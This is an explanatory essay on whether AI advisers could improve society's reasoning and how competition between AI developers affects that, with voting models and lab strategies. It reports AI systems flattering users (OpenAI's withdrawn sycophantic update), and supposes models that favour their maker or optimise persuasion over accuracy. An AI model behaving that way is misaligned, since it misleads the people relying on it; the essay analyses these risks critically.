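# Could advanced AI make society more rational, and does competition between developers help or hinder it?

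## What a more rational society would mean, and how AI companies compete

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that hold conversations, search the web and write reports have become everyday advisers. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reports OpenAI's figure of 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in late September 2026, and its statement that people increasingly ask the chatbot about health and money. Some writers hope that such systems will make societies better at judging what is true and what to do about it. Others doubt this, and much of the doubt concerns competition. A handful of companies are each trying to stay ahead of the rest, governments are watching their rivals abroad, and a system can succeed in that competition without improving anyone's judgement.

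### What "rational" means here

In this report, a rational society is one whose shared beliefs follow the evidence and whose institutions act on those beliefs to reach goals its members would endorse on reflection. People in such a society must be able to form accurate shared beliefs, foresee the results of their choices, and coordinate, which means reaching and keeping agreements that leave all parties better off than acting separately. Writers in the field use the word *epistemics* for how people and institutions work out what is true and how sure to be of it. Coordination is a separate ability, since two countries can agree on every fact about a shared fishery and still fish it until nothing is left.

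The British response to Covid-19 went wrong on all three counts. In early 2020 the UK had little testing and poor surveillance of the virus, and the health department gave ministers misleading assurances. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* says that decision makers therefore missed how far the infection had spread. By 13 March, the number of cases turned out to be several times the earlier estimate. In *Module 2 Report*, the inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, calls February 2020 a lost month. Modelling suggests that a lockdown one week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000 people, though any such figure depends on a model of an epidemic that did not happen.

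That was a failure of belief. The lockdown itself involved a failure of foresight, because none of the four governments (the UK government and those of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland) had a strategy for ending it when it began, and none looked hard enough at what closing schools would do to children. The governments also coordinated badly. People cross the borders between the four nations all the time, so each government's rules affected the others, but the prime minister and some of the other leaders did not trust one another. In Northern Ireland, the governing parties could not agree among themselves. Their autumn restrictions lapsed for a week and then came back, and that week coincided with a 25% rise in cases.

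The governments' response to the second wave of the pandemic fits these categories badly. Scientists had predicted the wave from early in the pandemic, and the data had improved by the autumn of 2020, but the governments still acted too late. Knowledge does no good until somebody with power acts on it, so we should be cautious about what we claim better advice, from AI or anyone else, would have achieved.

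Wealth doesn't supply these abilities either. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, observes in an interview with the researcher Carl Shulman that a society could in principle be very rich and still reason and debate poorly. Shulman thinks trustworthy AI advisers could have prevented much of the harm from Covid-19, which he estimates at more than $10 trillion. Given the yearly odds of a pandemic, he estimates that even $100 billion a year on prevention would have been worth spending. Rich countries could have afforded that. A plausible reason they didn't spend it is that companies can profit from a vaccine, but hardly anyone profits when the public has accurate beliefs about vaccines or when a disaster never occurs.

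Measles in the United States is a more recent case. The country has had a vaccine for decades, and in 2000 it declared the disease eliminated. On 17 November 2026 it lost that status, which happens when one strain circulates for twelve months or more, according to ABC News' *US officially loses measles elimination status, PAHO says* (2026). By then, health authorities had counted 5,412 infections that year, compared with fewer than 300 in 2024. Many public health experts blame falling vaccination. The share of kindergarten children who had received the vaccine fell from 95% in the 2019–20 school year, roughly the level health officials want for herd immunity, to 92% in 2025–26. Some of that fall may come from poor access to doctors and some from false beliefs, so this is not purely a case of bad reasoning, but the country did not lack money or science.

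The word "rational" also doesn't specify whose goals a society serves. A police state that knew exactly what its citizens thought, predicted every protest and coordinated its ministries perfectly would have all three abilities. Requiring "goals its members would endorse on reflection" excludes such a state, but adds a moral judgement that accuracy alone can't provide. In Harvard Gazette's *What if we used AI to strengthen democracy?*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier makes the related point that AI enhances the power of whoever uses it, including autocrats.

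Democracies face a version of this difficulty too. Hallett finds that the British government's scientific advisers produced high-quality advice at great speed, but that the advice was less useful than it could have been because the government never clearly stated what it was trying to achieve. Epidemiology can't determine how many extra infections are worth accepting for each week that schools stay open, and a better forecast of the epidemic wouldn't change that.

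### Institutions as information processors

Societies make most of their collective decisions through institutions such as parliaments, courts and government agencies. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, uses an idea from 1960s political science and treats an institution as a processor of information. The institution takes in votes, complaints, petitions, lawsuits and expert evidence (input), then weighs them and decides (processing). It announces and explains the decision, people see the results, and they object or adjust (feedback), which supplies the next round of input. Schneier similarly describes democracy as a system that combines information about what people want and turns it into policy.

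The connections between the stages matter as much as the stages. If votes and complaints don't affect decisions, or if nobody can understand a decision well enough to contest it, the institution stops correcting itself. Feedback did eventually correct British pandemic policy, but about a year late. In the autumn of 2020 the governments repeated many of the mistakes they had made that spring, but when the Delta variant appeared in March 2021, they delayed the planned easing of restrictions so that vaccination could catch up.

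Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give an example of how AI could disturb the loop without anyone behaving badly. Suppose an agency invites comments on a proposed rule and checks everyone's identity, so that nobody can pose as a thousand people. Officials have long taken a well-written letter as a rough sign that the sender knows and cares about the subject. Once everybody has an AI to draft the letter, officials can no longer infer effort or conviction from fluency, and they can misread the public even though every letter is honest. The draft claims more generally that harms of this sort appear only in the aggregate, so testing one AI model's answers one at a time will not find them. It also allows that making writing and organising easier might make new and better institutions possible. Its model of the loop is a simplification, since real institutions often do several of these things at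 once, and it helps identify where problems could arise but not how large they will be.

### How companies make a chatbot

Competition between developers reaches the public's beliefs mainly through the choices they make in training, so the steps are worth knowing.

Training starts with an enormous collection of text. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple connected units with a number called a weight on each connection. The network predicts the next piece of a passage, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights to make the error a little smaller. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that, over a vast number of repetitions, the network picks up patterns that no programmer wrote in by hand. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly, whether or not the continuation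 is true.

Post-training is the stage after this, in which developers adjust the model to behave in the ways they want, often by rewarding answers that score well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) sets out the procedure for ChatGPT. The company first trains the base model further on examples of ideal answers, which people or existing models have written. Then comes reinforcement learning:

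1. The model receives a prompt and writes responses.
2. OpenAI rates each response with a reward signal, which is the score that post-training pushes the model to raise.
3. An update to the model makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

OpenAI combines several reward signals that cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's written rules for its models, and whether users like it. Evidence of what users like comes from user signals such as thumbs-up clicks, choices between two answers and return visits.

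Everything then depends on how much each signal counts. In the simplest arrangement, with only two signals, the total reward would be

R = (1 − w) × correctness + w × liking

where w is the share of the weight that goes to what users like. (The real arrangement is surely messier.) Take some made-up numbers. A blunt, accurate answer scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for liking; a pleasant answer with a mistake in it scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w is 0.2, the blunt answer wins by 0.80 to 0.66. If w is 0.5, the pleasant one wins by 0.75 to 0.65. The switch comes at w = 0.375. Nobody at the company has to want a flattering model. Somebody only has to raise w a bit too far, perhaps for good reasons.

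Something like this seems to have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released a model update that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal, among other changes. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it tended to agree with or praise users when the evidence did not warrant it.

After training and before a release, OpenAI gives the candidate model to a small number of users in an A/B test and looks at their clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. So popularity can help decide which model is released, even if clicks were never used in training.

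Bengio and colleagues find that since January 2025, improvements in AI capabilities have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when models run, rather than from larger models alone. A company that hurries to make its model more capable is therefore working on the same stage of training that shapes how the model treats its users.

### What companies and states compete for

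In competitive development, companies or states build AI while each tries to stay ahead of rivals in ability, users, revenue or power. Bengio and colleagues warn that the pace can pressure developers to put speed before managing risks. How that pressure affects a model's honesty probably depends on what the developer is trying to win.

Companies compete first of all to have the most capable model, which is extraordinarily expensive. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). A better model can bring in money quickly. OpenAI told investors in October 2026 that growth had sped up after it launched GPT-6 Astra, taking annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) to $50 billion, according to a source in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises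 USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*.

Competition for users has tightened. ChatGPT's share of web visits to AI assistants fell from 71.8% in October 2025 to 56.4% in September 2026, while Google's Gemini rose from 13.6% to 25.0% and Claude from 2.3% to 9.6%. Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) reports these estimates from the analytics firm Similarweb. They exclude phone apps and programs that call a model directly. ChatGPT lost share because the others grew faster, though its own visits also grew slightly between January and September.

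Revenue does not always depend on those visits. Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about thirteen times as much as a year before, and Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI* attributes 79% of it to customers who pay by how much they use the models. Much of that demand is for Claude Code, a programming tool. Customers who pay for working software soon notice when it doesn't run, so Anthropic probably has a financial reason to make its models accurate, at least on tasks where mistakes are easy to see. Someone who asks a free chatbot whether they were right in a family quarrel has no similar way to tell if the answer is wrong. ChatGPT began showing advertisements to free users in early 2026, which gives OpenAI another reason to want them to return.

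Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) describes the listing as the largest stock-market debut on record and the first by a major AI lab. The prospectus warned buyers that advanced systems could produce outputs that "could be interpreted as coercive, deceptive, or manipulative", according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026).

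Rivalry between states is harder to quantify, because companies build nearly all the leading models and governments mostly act through them. Of the twelve language systems that Bengio and colleagues list as examples, five are Chinese, three are American, and Canada, France, South Korea and Switzerland have one each. The list is not a ranking of national strength. The Swiss model is the only one built by public institutions, and Schneier welcomes it as a counterweight to companies that develop AI for profit.

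Governments are also customers, and they can want different things from a model than the public does. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Infobae reports that Claude then rose to first place in Apple's US App Store.

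## The argument that AI would improve collective judgement

Several writers who study the long-run effects of AI think it could help whole societies make better judgements and decisions. They argue that AI makes investigation easy and spreads specialist knowledge to non-specialists. They also argue that people can test an AI's honesty more thoroughly than a person's, and that once an AI adviser has a good public record, ignoring it damages a politician's standing. In their view, better judgement then helps people choose better tools, which improve their judgement further. Some of these premises are much better supported than others.

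### From cheap research to better decisions

Societies already agree on questions where the evidence is overwhelming, such as whether germs cause disease. Lukas Finnveden, in *Project ideas*, argues that advanced AI would make so much skilled thinking available that people could assemble equally strong evidence on much harder questions.

*Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives rough prices for this kind of work. Checking one social media post and drafting a correction might take a model about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which cost between one and ten cents at the time. That is too much for every reader to pay on every post, but very little for a post that thousands of people will see. Flagging every misleading sentence in an hour's reading costs more. Thirty pages of twenty sentences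 each, with five model calls per sentence and 1,000 tokens per call, come to 3 million tokens, or anywhere from a dollar to hundreds of dollars. So in 2025 such research was already cheap when many people could share the result, but considerably more expensive when each person wanted their own.

The premise about specialist knowledge comes from Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly*, which says that much of what people know sits in expert communities and reaches outsiders slowly, even when they badly need it, whereas a single AI can draw on many fields at once. Shulman gives an example in the 80,000 Hours interview. In 2020, the people who best understood vaccine development tended to think that a Covid-19 vaccine could arrive much faster than any before it. Others looked at how slow past trials had been and didn't adjust for the new mRNA technology or for governments' willingness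 to hurry. The better-informed view gained some influence, but less than it deserved.

Research that is easy to produce still won't settle questions if nobody trusts its source, so the argument depends heavily on the premise about honesty. Finnveden argues that experimenters can control what an AI has seen. They can train a model only on text from before a certain date, ask it about later events, score the answers, change the method and start again. They can't do this with an economist, who already knows about the crash of 2008 and can't forget it. If a model keeps getting unseen questions right, that is evidence that its methods work and that it honestly reports what it finds. Finnveden adds that confidence in an AI's motives will sometimes require significant progress on alignment, which is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend.

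A model can score well on such tests and still favour its maker. Shulman imagines somebody asking ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and getting back a rule that suits OpenAI. Forethought proposes checking for this with a "flip test", which means asking the same question twice with the organisations' names swapped and seeing whether the advice changes. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Finnveden suggests that groups with different politics could also train their own truth-seeking systems and see whether the answers converge. If a conservative party's AI and a socialist party's AI gave the same answer about a vaccine, each party could accept it without having to trust the other.

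All of this works best on questions whose answers can eventually be checked. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) think that trust earned on forecasts and mathematics could carry over to more controversial questions, where checking is harder. They may be right, but a good record of predicting elections and interest rates is only indirect evidence about whether to follow a system's advice on going to war.

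A good record is also supposed to change what politicians can get away with. Shulman illustrates this with the Covid-19 pandemic. Local officials in Wuhan had reason to play down the outbreak, since bad news could hurt their careers. With an AI adviser that set out what the country as a whole needed, they could have followed its advice and pointed to it afterwards. National leaders would have had systems that pieced together the mixed reports from lower officials and forecast how an uncontrolled epidemic would harm the regime.

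In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped others from testing for the virus while it developed its own test, which it botched. A trusted adviser could have told the White House how the delay would affect the epidemic and the president's chances of re-election. Operation Warp Speed, a later American programme, paid for mass production of vaccines before the trials had finished. Shulman thinks it would have been worth spending at least ten times as much. Politicians held back partly because they feared the embarrassment of buying a vaccine that didn't work, whereas nobody would have blamed them for deaths caused by ordinary caution.

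Shulman imagines a system called HonestGPT, whose estimates are public and whose accuracy is widely known. Politicians who followed its advice would have an excuse if they were unlucky, while those who ignored it and turned out to be wrong would look much worse than they would without the system. The advice would therefore affect the incentives of people in power as well as their beliefs.

That is a better answer to failures like Britain's late response to the second wave than "give ministers more information", but the story is told with hindsight, and the adviser in it is right at every step. Wiblin objects that politics is competitive, and that an opposition party could ask its own AI how to delay the vaccine until after the election. Shulman replies that such sabotage benefits a party only when the public blames the wrong people. He thinks the effect on politicians could be enormous if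 even 5% of voters asked a reliable AI who was responsible and voted accordingly, though nobody knows whether voters would do this.

The argument also depends on somebody building and selling the honest adviser. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect users in an open market to prefer honest and reliable models, in which case competition would push developers to build them, but they flag this preference as an assumption. Shulman finds the evidence mixed. There is little demand for a service that openly promises to lie, and even the Soviet party newspaper was called *Pravda*, "truth". But people with a choice of media tend to pick the ones that confirm their prejudices. He can imagine products that reason normally about code and plumbing but apply a different standard to the customer's religion or party and give a respectable-sounding reason for it. Forethought adds that a company could use something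 like its own profits as a training signal without recognising that this might bias what the model tells people.

### What the tools might look like

Provenance tracing would let a reader see where a claim came from. Suppose a news article reports that a drug halves the risk of stroke. The reader taps the sentence, and it opens into a tree: the article cites a press release, the release cites a trial, and the trial had 90 patients and a sponsor with a stake in the result. In Forethought's sketch, software would build the tree as follows:

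1. It breaks documents into single claims and marks each one as new or borrowed, and as fact or opinion.
2. It follows citations backwards, and guesses at the likely source where the author gave none.
3. It scores each link for reliability, looking for conflicts of interest and for sources that only cite one another.
4. It stores the results in a public database, where people can endorse or dispute a particular link.

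The sketch finds no obvious technical barrier, although a model that makes occasional mistakes will make many over a long chain of steps. Tracing who cited whom is mostly a matter of checking records. Scoring the sources is harder to get right because how far to believe them is partly a matter of opinion, and people who dislike a score will say the tool is biased.

Another proposal, from Forethought, would extend Community Notes from the social network X to the whole web, with AI writing the notes. On X, users write short corrections to misleading posts, and the site displays a note only if readers across the political spectrum find it helpful. Bots already write some of these notes. Under Forethought's proposal, a second AI model would predict whether a broad range of readers would approve of a note, so that it could appear before a false story spreads. Readers' actual ratings would then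 correct the prediction. The main obstacle is that the system would do the most good if nearly everybody had it, but few people care enough to install it.

Those two tools deal with belief. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, Zershaaneh Qureshi's 2025 article for 80,000 Hours, puts equal weight on tools for coordination. A negotiation system could simulate thousands of hours of bargaining and search a huge number of possible deals for one that all sides prefer. Human negotiators often hide information because revealing it weakens their position, so they miss deals that both sides would have taken. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a system in which two AI delegates could share everything, output only the agreed terms and then forget the rest, which people can't do. Each side would still have to check that the other's delegate forgets and that the other side keeps its promises.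 For the second check, Qureshi suggests AI systems that monitor compliance impartially.

### Feedback in both directions

Forethought argues that gains in reasoning reinforce themselves, because people with good information and good reasoning tools find it easier to recognise what would improve their reasoning further. It gives the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment as examples. Poor reasoning can also reinforce itself. Cults, for example, often get members to cut off friends who might question the group, which leaves nobody to point out the mistake.

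Honesty can also settle at a high or a low level and stay there, which Forethought compares to corruption. When most public statements are true, a lie stands out and somebody takes the trouble to expose it, so liars don't benefit, but this deterrent disappears when everybody lies. New technology can move a society from one level to the other by changing how easy it is to lie and to catch liars.

*The good, the bad and the ugly* sorts the possible effects of AI into the three groups in its title. The good effects are the improvements described so far. The bad ones are harms that nobody intends: events move too fast for people to follow, plausible but wrong text piles up in subjects where checking is hard, fabricated video makes real video less convincing, and people trust a mediocre early tool so much that they don't switch to a better one. The ugly ones are deliberate harms, such as tailored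 propaganda, campaigns to discredit fact-checkers, and surveillance so detailed that people become afraid to think aloud.

Two feedback loops are specific to AI. Developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote, so errors can pass from one generation to the next. Users also learn what to expect from AI by using early systems, and their expectations shape what companies can sell them later.

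Two things kept such spirals in check in the past. Continually pushing a society's beliefs in one direction took many people's effort, so a regime that distorted the truth needed willing accomplices, and people and institutions had time to adapt. AI could do this work without accomplices and change the information people receive faster than they can adapt. Forethought concludes that a society could get stuck in an extremely good state or an extremely bad one. In the good state, deception is hard, so politicians mostly don't try it, and anybody can use what specialists know. In the bad state, people retreat into bubbles run by their AI systems, and the companies and governments that pollute public information may end up confused by it themselves, because their own models learn from it.

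Some people might choose to use AI in ways that worsen their own judgement. Finnveden expects many to rely on AI assistants to filter what they read, partly as a defence against manipulation. Some will ask the assistant to protect them from views they find reprehensible. If one of those views is correct, they may never find out.

The historical examples support the idea that good and bad reasoning can each reinforce itself. They provide much less evidence about whether AI will be strong enough to overcome the usual checks, and Forethought gives no numerical estimate of this. It suspects that the danger of getting stuck is greater with bad reasoning, though it hasn't looked into this deeply.

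In *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory*, Raymond Douglas builds a much stronger claim on the upward spiral. Douglas reasons that because hardly anybody wants the world to end, humanity would destroy itself only through a failure to work together, to steer institutions or to understand what was happening. On this view, a society that reached a certain level of shared reasoning and coordination could largely eliminate the risk of destroying itself, perhaps for good. Douglas thinks reaching that level might deserve an even higher priority than technical work on aligning AI.

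Douglas concedes that the threshold may be very high, and that some disagreements don't come from error. A person with a dying relative might knowingly accept a serious risk from AI in return for faster medical progress. Putting a dictator in charge is an easy way to make a society coherent enough not to destroy itself, so the hard part is doing it while preserving what is good. A commenter on the proposal doubts that any fixed threshold exists, since new problems will keep requiring better methods. Douglas agrees, and restates the aim as a tipping point after which a society can keep solving problems as they come up. This version is more believable, but reaching the tipping point would no longer guarantee permanent safety.

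### A vote among 101 people

A simple voting model shows how small improvements in individuals' judgement could add up to large ones in a group's, and how a shared AI could undo them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* traces the result to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. In the model, a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each voter has the same probability *p* of being right, *p* is greater than one half, and the voters' errors are independent, then the majority is more likely to be right the larger the group is, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

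If 101 voters are each right 55% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about 16% of the time. If an AI raises each voter's accuracy to 60% and their errors stay independent, the majority will be wrong only about 2% of the time.

Now suppose all 101 people ask the same assistant and vote as it advises. They will all be right or all be wrong, so their 101 votes carry no more information than one. Even if the assistant is right 80% of the time, far more often than any one of them, the group's accuracy falls from 84% to 80%.

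Real people would follow it only some of the time. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, sets out a standard model of this, in which each voter copies an "opinion leader" with a fixed probability and otherwise uses their own judgement. Call that probability *f*. When the leader is right, each voter is right with probability *f* + (1 − *f*)*p*. When the leader is wrong, this falls to (1 − *f*)*p*. With an assistant that is right 80% of the time and voters who are right 55% of the time on their own, the results for 101 voters are roughly these:

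| Chance that each voter copies the assistant | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 84% |
| 10% | 87% |
| 20% | 82% |
| 30% | 80% |
| 100% | 80% |

A little copying helps. But when members copy the assistant 30% of the time, the group is hardly ever right when the assistant is wrong, so its answer effectively determines the group's. Larger groups can tolerate even less copying. A very large electorate can outvote a mistaken assistant only if (1 − *f*)*p* stays above one half, where *f* is how often each voter copies the assistant and *p* is the chance that a voter judging independently is right. For *p* = 55%, *f* must stay below about 9%. A million such voters would practically always be right if they voted independently, but if each copied the assistant 10% of the time, they would be right only when the assistant was.

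*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for the loss. If γ is the correlation between any two voters, then *n* voters are worth about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)γ) independent ones, and never more than 1/γ, however large the group. With a correlation of 0.1, our 101 voters are worth about nine independent voters, and a whole country about ten.

An obvious remedy is to ask several different assistants. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that with 20 independent advisers, each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, yet at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of cases. A user could easily mistake a reliable panel for a confused one. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Advisers that make similar errors can all agree on a wrong answer, and a user who sees only their answers can't distinguish this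 from agreement on a right one.

Competition between developers might help here, because rival companies' models could make different mistakes. But if the companies train on much the same text with much the same methods, their models won't necessarily give independent answers. Agreement between two parties' own AIs would then be less reassuring too.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that there is a fundamental tension between voters' competence and their independence. A good shared source makes people better informed and also makes them wrong on the same occasions. The model leaves a lot out, of course. Many political choices have no correct answer, and an assistant that gave people evidence to weigh for themselves would do less damage to their independence than one that gave them conclusions. (The hopeful writers are themselves a small correlated panel. Finnveden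 credits Shulman with many of the ideas in *Project ideas*, and Qureshi's article draws extensively on Forethought.)

### Objections and replies

AI improves fastest where people can quickly check its answers. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* gives this as part of the reason AI is so good at programming, since people can test code by running it. Nobody can check a grand strategy or a philosophical argument that way. Finnveden contrasts "building", which includes work on new technology, with "understanding", which includes forecasting, policy and ethics. Building usually gets better feedback, allows more precise mathematics and attracts less political bias. If AI speeds up building more than understanding, societies could get dangerous inventions sooner without a matching gain in the wisdom to handle them.

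Training can make this worse. People are bad at telling in the moment whether an explanation has clarified something or merely feels satisfying, so a model trained on their approval may become persuasive instead of accurate. Giving too much weight to users' likes produces flattery for the same reason.

The main reply is that researchers could learn from questions with known answers and apply the lessons to questions without them. For instance, they could find out which kinds of argument persuade people equally well whether the conclusion is true or false, and train an AI to point them out. They could also work on *scalable oversight*, methods such as debate between AIs that help people judge work they couldn't have done themselves. Forethought adds that many useful tools need only the general good sense that models already have. But it admits that using AI to judge AI may compound small errors,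 and that it has no clear picture of a solution. The objection only slightly weakens the case for fact-checking or short-range forecasting, but it weakens Douglas's case much more, because steering a civilisation away from disaster depends heavily on the kind of judgement that is hardest to check.

People had similar hopes for the internet. One commenter on Douglas's proposal says that someone in 1980, told about both the internet and a chatbot as good as Claude 4, would have expected the internet to do more to promote sensible decisions, but that in practice it was not great at this. Another, who went online in the early 1990s, remembers the internet as surprisingly cooperative and says the trouble started when Facebook began to measure engagement and learned that rage increased it.

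Douglas accepts that today's models will, by default, make things both better and worse, but sees three differences from social media. The head of a leading AI company is probably more worried about causing a catastrophe than the head of a social network was. Control over AI is concentrated, so it may be easier to steer. And much of the benefit comes from informing a small number of powerful people, which doesn't require changing everybody's habits. However, executives' worries only help if they act on them while rivals are gaining on them. According to the commenter, Facebook's early product also worked reasonably well until the company started trying to raise its metrics.

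Concentrated control also worries some people, because better reasoning and coordination serve whoever has them. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) warns that coordination tools could help small cliques gain and keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments could set off a race to extort opponents with credible threats. A commenter on Douglas's proposal describes another bad outcome, in which a few factions are each peaceful and well coordinated internally, but each is wrong about something crucial and they are in bitter conflict with one another.

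Qureshi replies that truly malicious people are uncommon, and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or from failing to find a better deal. This is plausible for most decisions, but it is less reassuring about a seizure of power, which needs only one capable group. Qureshi therefore wants many people and institutions to have the tools.

Even wide access wouldn't help inside a dictatorship. Shulman points out that the Soviet Union ended partly because Gorbachev reached the top while believing that much of the system was terrible. A regime that used AI to raise its officials' scores on a loyalty index might never again promote someone like him, and its leaders might end up believing their own propaganda. Shulman's best guess is still that AI will greatly improve public reasoning overall, with people largely converging on the facts where there are any.

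People who rely on AI may also stop thinking well for themselves. Forethought lists this among the risks but gives no data on how large the effect is. Finnveden raises another concern, that AI could remove one of the pressures that keep beliefs accurate. Until now, groups have needed reasonably accurate beliefs to gain and keep influence. If AI systems make all the decisions that matter, a group could believe almost anything and lose nothing by it. Finnveden isn't sure how important this pressure has been, but can't rule out that it has mattered.

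AI could instead help people exercise their own judgement. Finnveden suggests systems that search a user's opinions for contradictions, set practice questions, or explain how someone with the opposite politics would answer an argument. Relying on an expert can also be rational, as everybody does with doctors. But people need some judgement of their own to pick the right expert, and a bad adviser with a loyal following can keep recommending itself. Forethought calls this *trust lock-in* and wants outsiders to be able to inspect these systems, so that users have evidence besides the adviser's own claims.

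The last two objections are about timing. One is that companies will build the tools anyway if they are valuable, so no special effort is needed. The other is that the tools will come too late, after AI has forced the decisions they were meant to improve. Qureshi and others answer with *differential technology development*, which means trying to make protective technologies arrive before dangerous ones.

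Qureshi uses mRNA vaccines to illustrate the gap between when a technology becomes possible and when it becomes available. Researchers had proved the underlying technology by the mid-2000s, but the first Covid-19 vaccines to use it arrived only in late 2020. The gap is likely to be wider where there is less profit. Traders will pay for financial forecasts, so those will come without help, but there is much less money in forecasting other things or in helping people reason about ethics. Forethought doubts that anybody could bring an important tool forward by decades. The gain might be a few weeks or months for the most profitable tools, and many months or even years for neglected ones. That could still be enough to develop, say, a reliable way of verifying a weapons ban before the weapon itself exists. People can also speed up these tools without anyone's permission, by collecting training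 data or writing tests for developers to compete on, whereas slowing a dangerous technology usually requires agreement.

The same work could also bring the dangers of AI sooner. A system that forecasts well may also plan well, and an AI that plans well is harder to control. Qureshi thinks a few small projects add little to the billions that companies already spend, and recommends starting with safer tools such as fact-checkers.

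In response to the objection that these tools would arrive too late, Douglas argues that existing models could already do much more than people ask of them. The tools that everybody needs don't require much more capable AI, and the jobs that do, such as brokering agreements between countries, need only a few users. Douglas admits that the plan fails if AI progress becomes extremely fast. Institutions can also be slow to adopt AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that British and American civil servants in sensitive jobs couldn't easily use the best publicly available models.

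Finnveden gives another reason to start early. On many controversial questions, nobody yet knows which side a careful AI would support. People who are confident in their views should expect it to agree with them, so they have some reason to accept a fair method now. Once the AI has answered, the side it disagrees with will have a motive to say that the method was never reliable.

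## The argument for pursuing that goal by competing, and models of technology races

An honest AI adviser can help people only once someone has built it and people use it. Some AI companies treat this as a reason to be among the leaders, because whoever makes the most-used models decides how honest they are. The argument isn't purely commercial, since some of the people behind it worried about AI long before there was money in it. Whether the strategy works depends largely on how other companies respond, which researchers study using models of technology races.

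### The case for being at the front

The argument rests on the premise that powerful AI is coming whether or not any particular company builds it. On this view, if a careful company stays out, powerful AI still arrives, and the company's customers, researchers and influence go to somebody less careful. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train its models in how to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the company's decision to build a technology it considers dangerous as "a calculated bet". They write that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave the frontier to others.

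A leading company controls its own products, including how much users' approval counts in post-training, and has the most capable models to study. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks access to such models matters a great deal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares slowing down in 2023 to work on the safety of that year's models with studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Success also makes a company more likely to be heard. Askell and colleagues say that Anthropic's revenue gives it more influence over policy and industry norms. Because Amodei runs one of the leading companies, lawmakers have more reason to read his complaint in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI.

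*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how Anthropic can influence its rivals through what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes its safety methods so other companies can adopt them. It also competes for staff, and many recruits choose it because of some responsible practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have the same effect.

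OpenAI's version of the argument is about timing. It has long defended releasing models gradually, so that people and institutions can adapt while mistakes still do fairly little harm. Elon Musk's company xAI says it is building a truth-seeking AI, which would be a reason to want xAI ahead of any rival whose models don't seek the truth.

Amodei acknowledges that a company can do more to raise other developers' standards when it leads, but that its lead also speeds up the whole field. He thinks that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and that the company has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

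### An older plan and what may have come of it

Well before the present companies existed, people tried both to improve public reasoning and to build safe AI first. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announced that it "seriously intends to build a true general intelligence". According to *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the accompanying forecast was that this would take five to twenty years, and probably eight to ten. The hurry came from fear that nanotechnology would arrive before safe AI. One estimate quoted in the post predicted a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015 and gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving.

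Yudkowsky later wrote a long series of essays on how to think more clearly, and they grew into the online forum LessWrong. Its members spoke of "raising the sanity waterline". They hoped that essays, rather than AI tools, would make society more rational, and that people who reasoned better, alone and in groups, would come to understand the dangers of AI and do something useful about them.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who took part in these discussions from early on, argues that the plan to build safe AI first did lasting harm by helping to inspire the founding of DeepMind and, through it, the other AI companies now racing each other. Dai says he warned Yudkowsky at the time that the plan was very unlikely to succeed and would probably backfire in this way.

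The charge is hard to test. Neural networks began to work well because computing power and data became cheap, and large companies would surely have noticed that without help from a small institute. The plan may have changed who led the field, and perhaps brought the race forward by some years. But the same worry about who would otherwise win kept leading people to start competitors. Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI partly because they didn't trust Google, which by then owned DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build AI more carefully.

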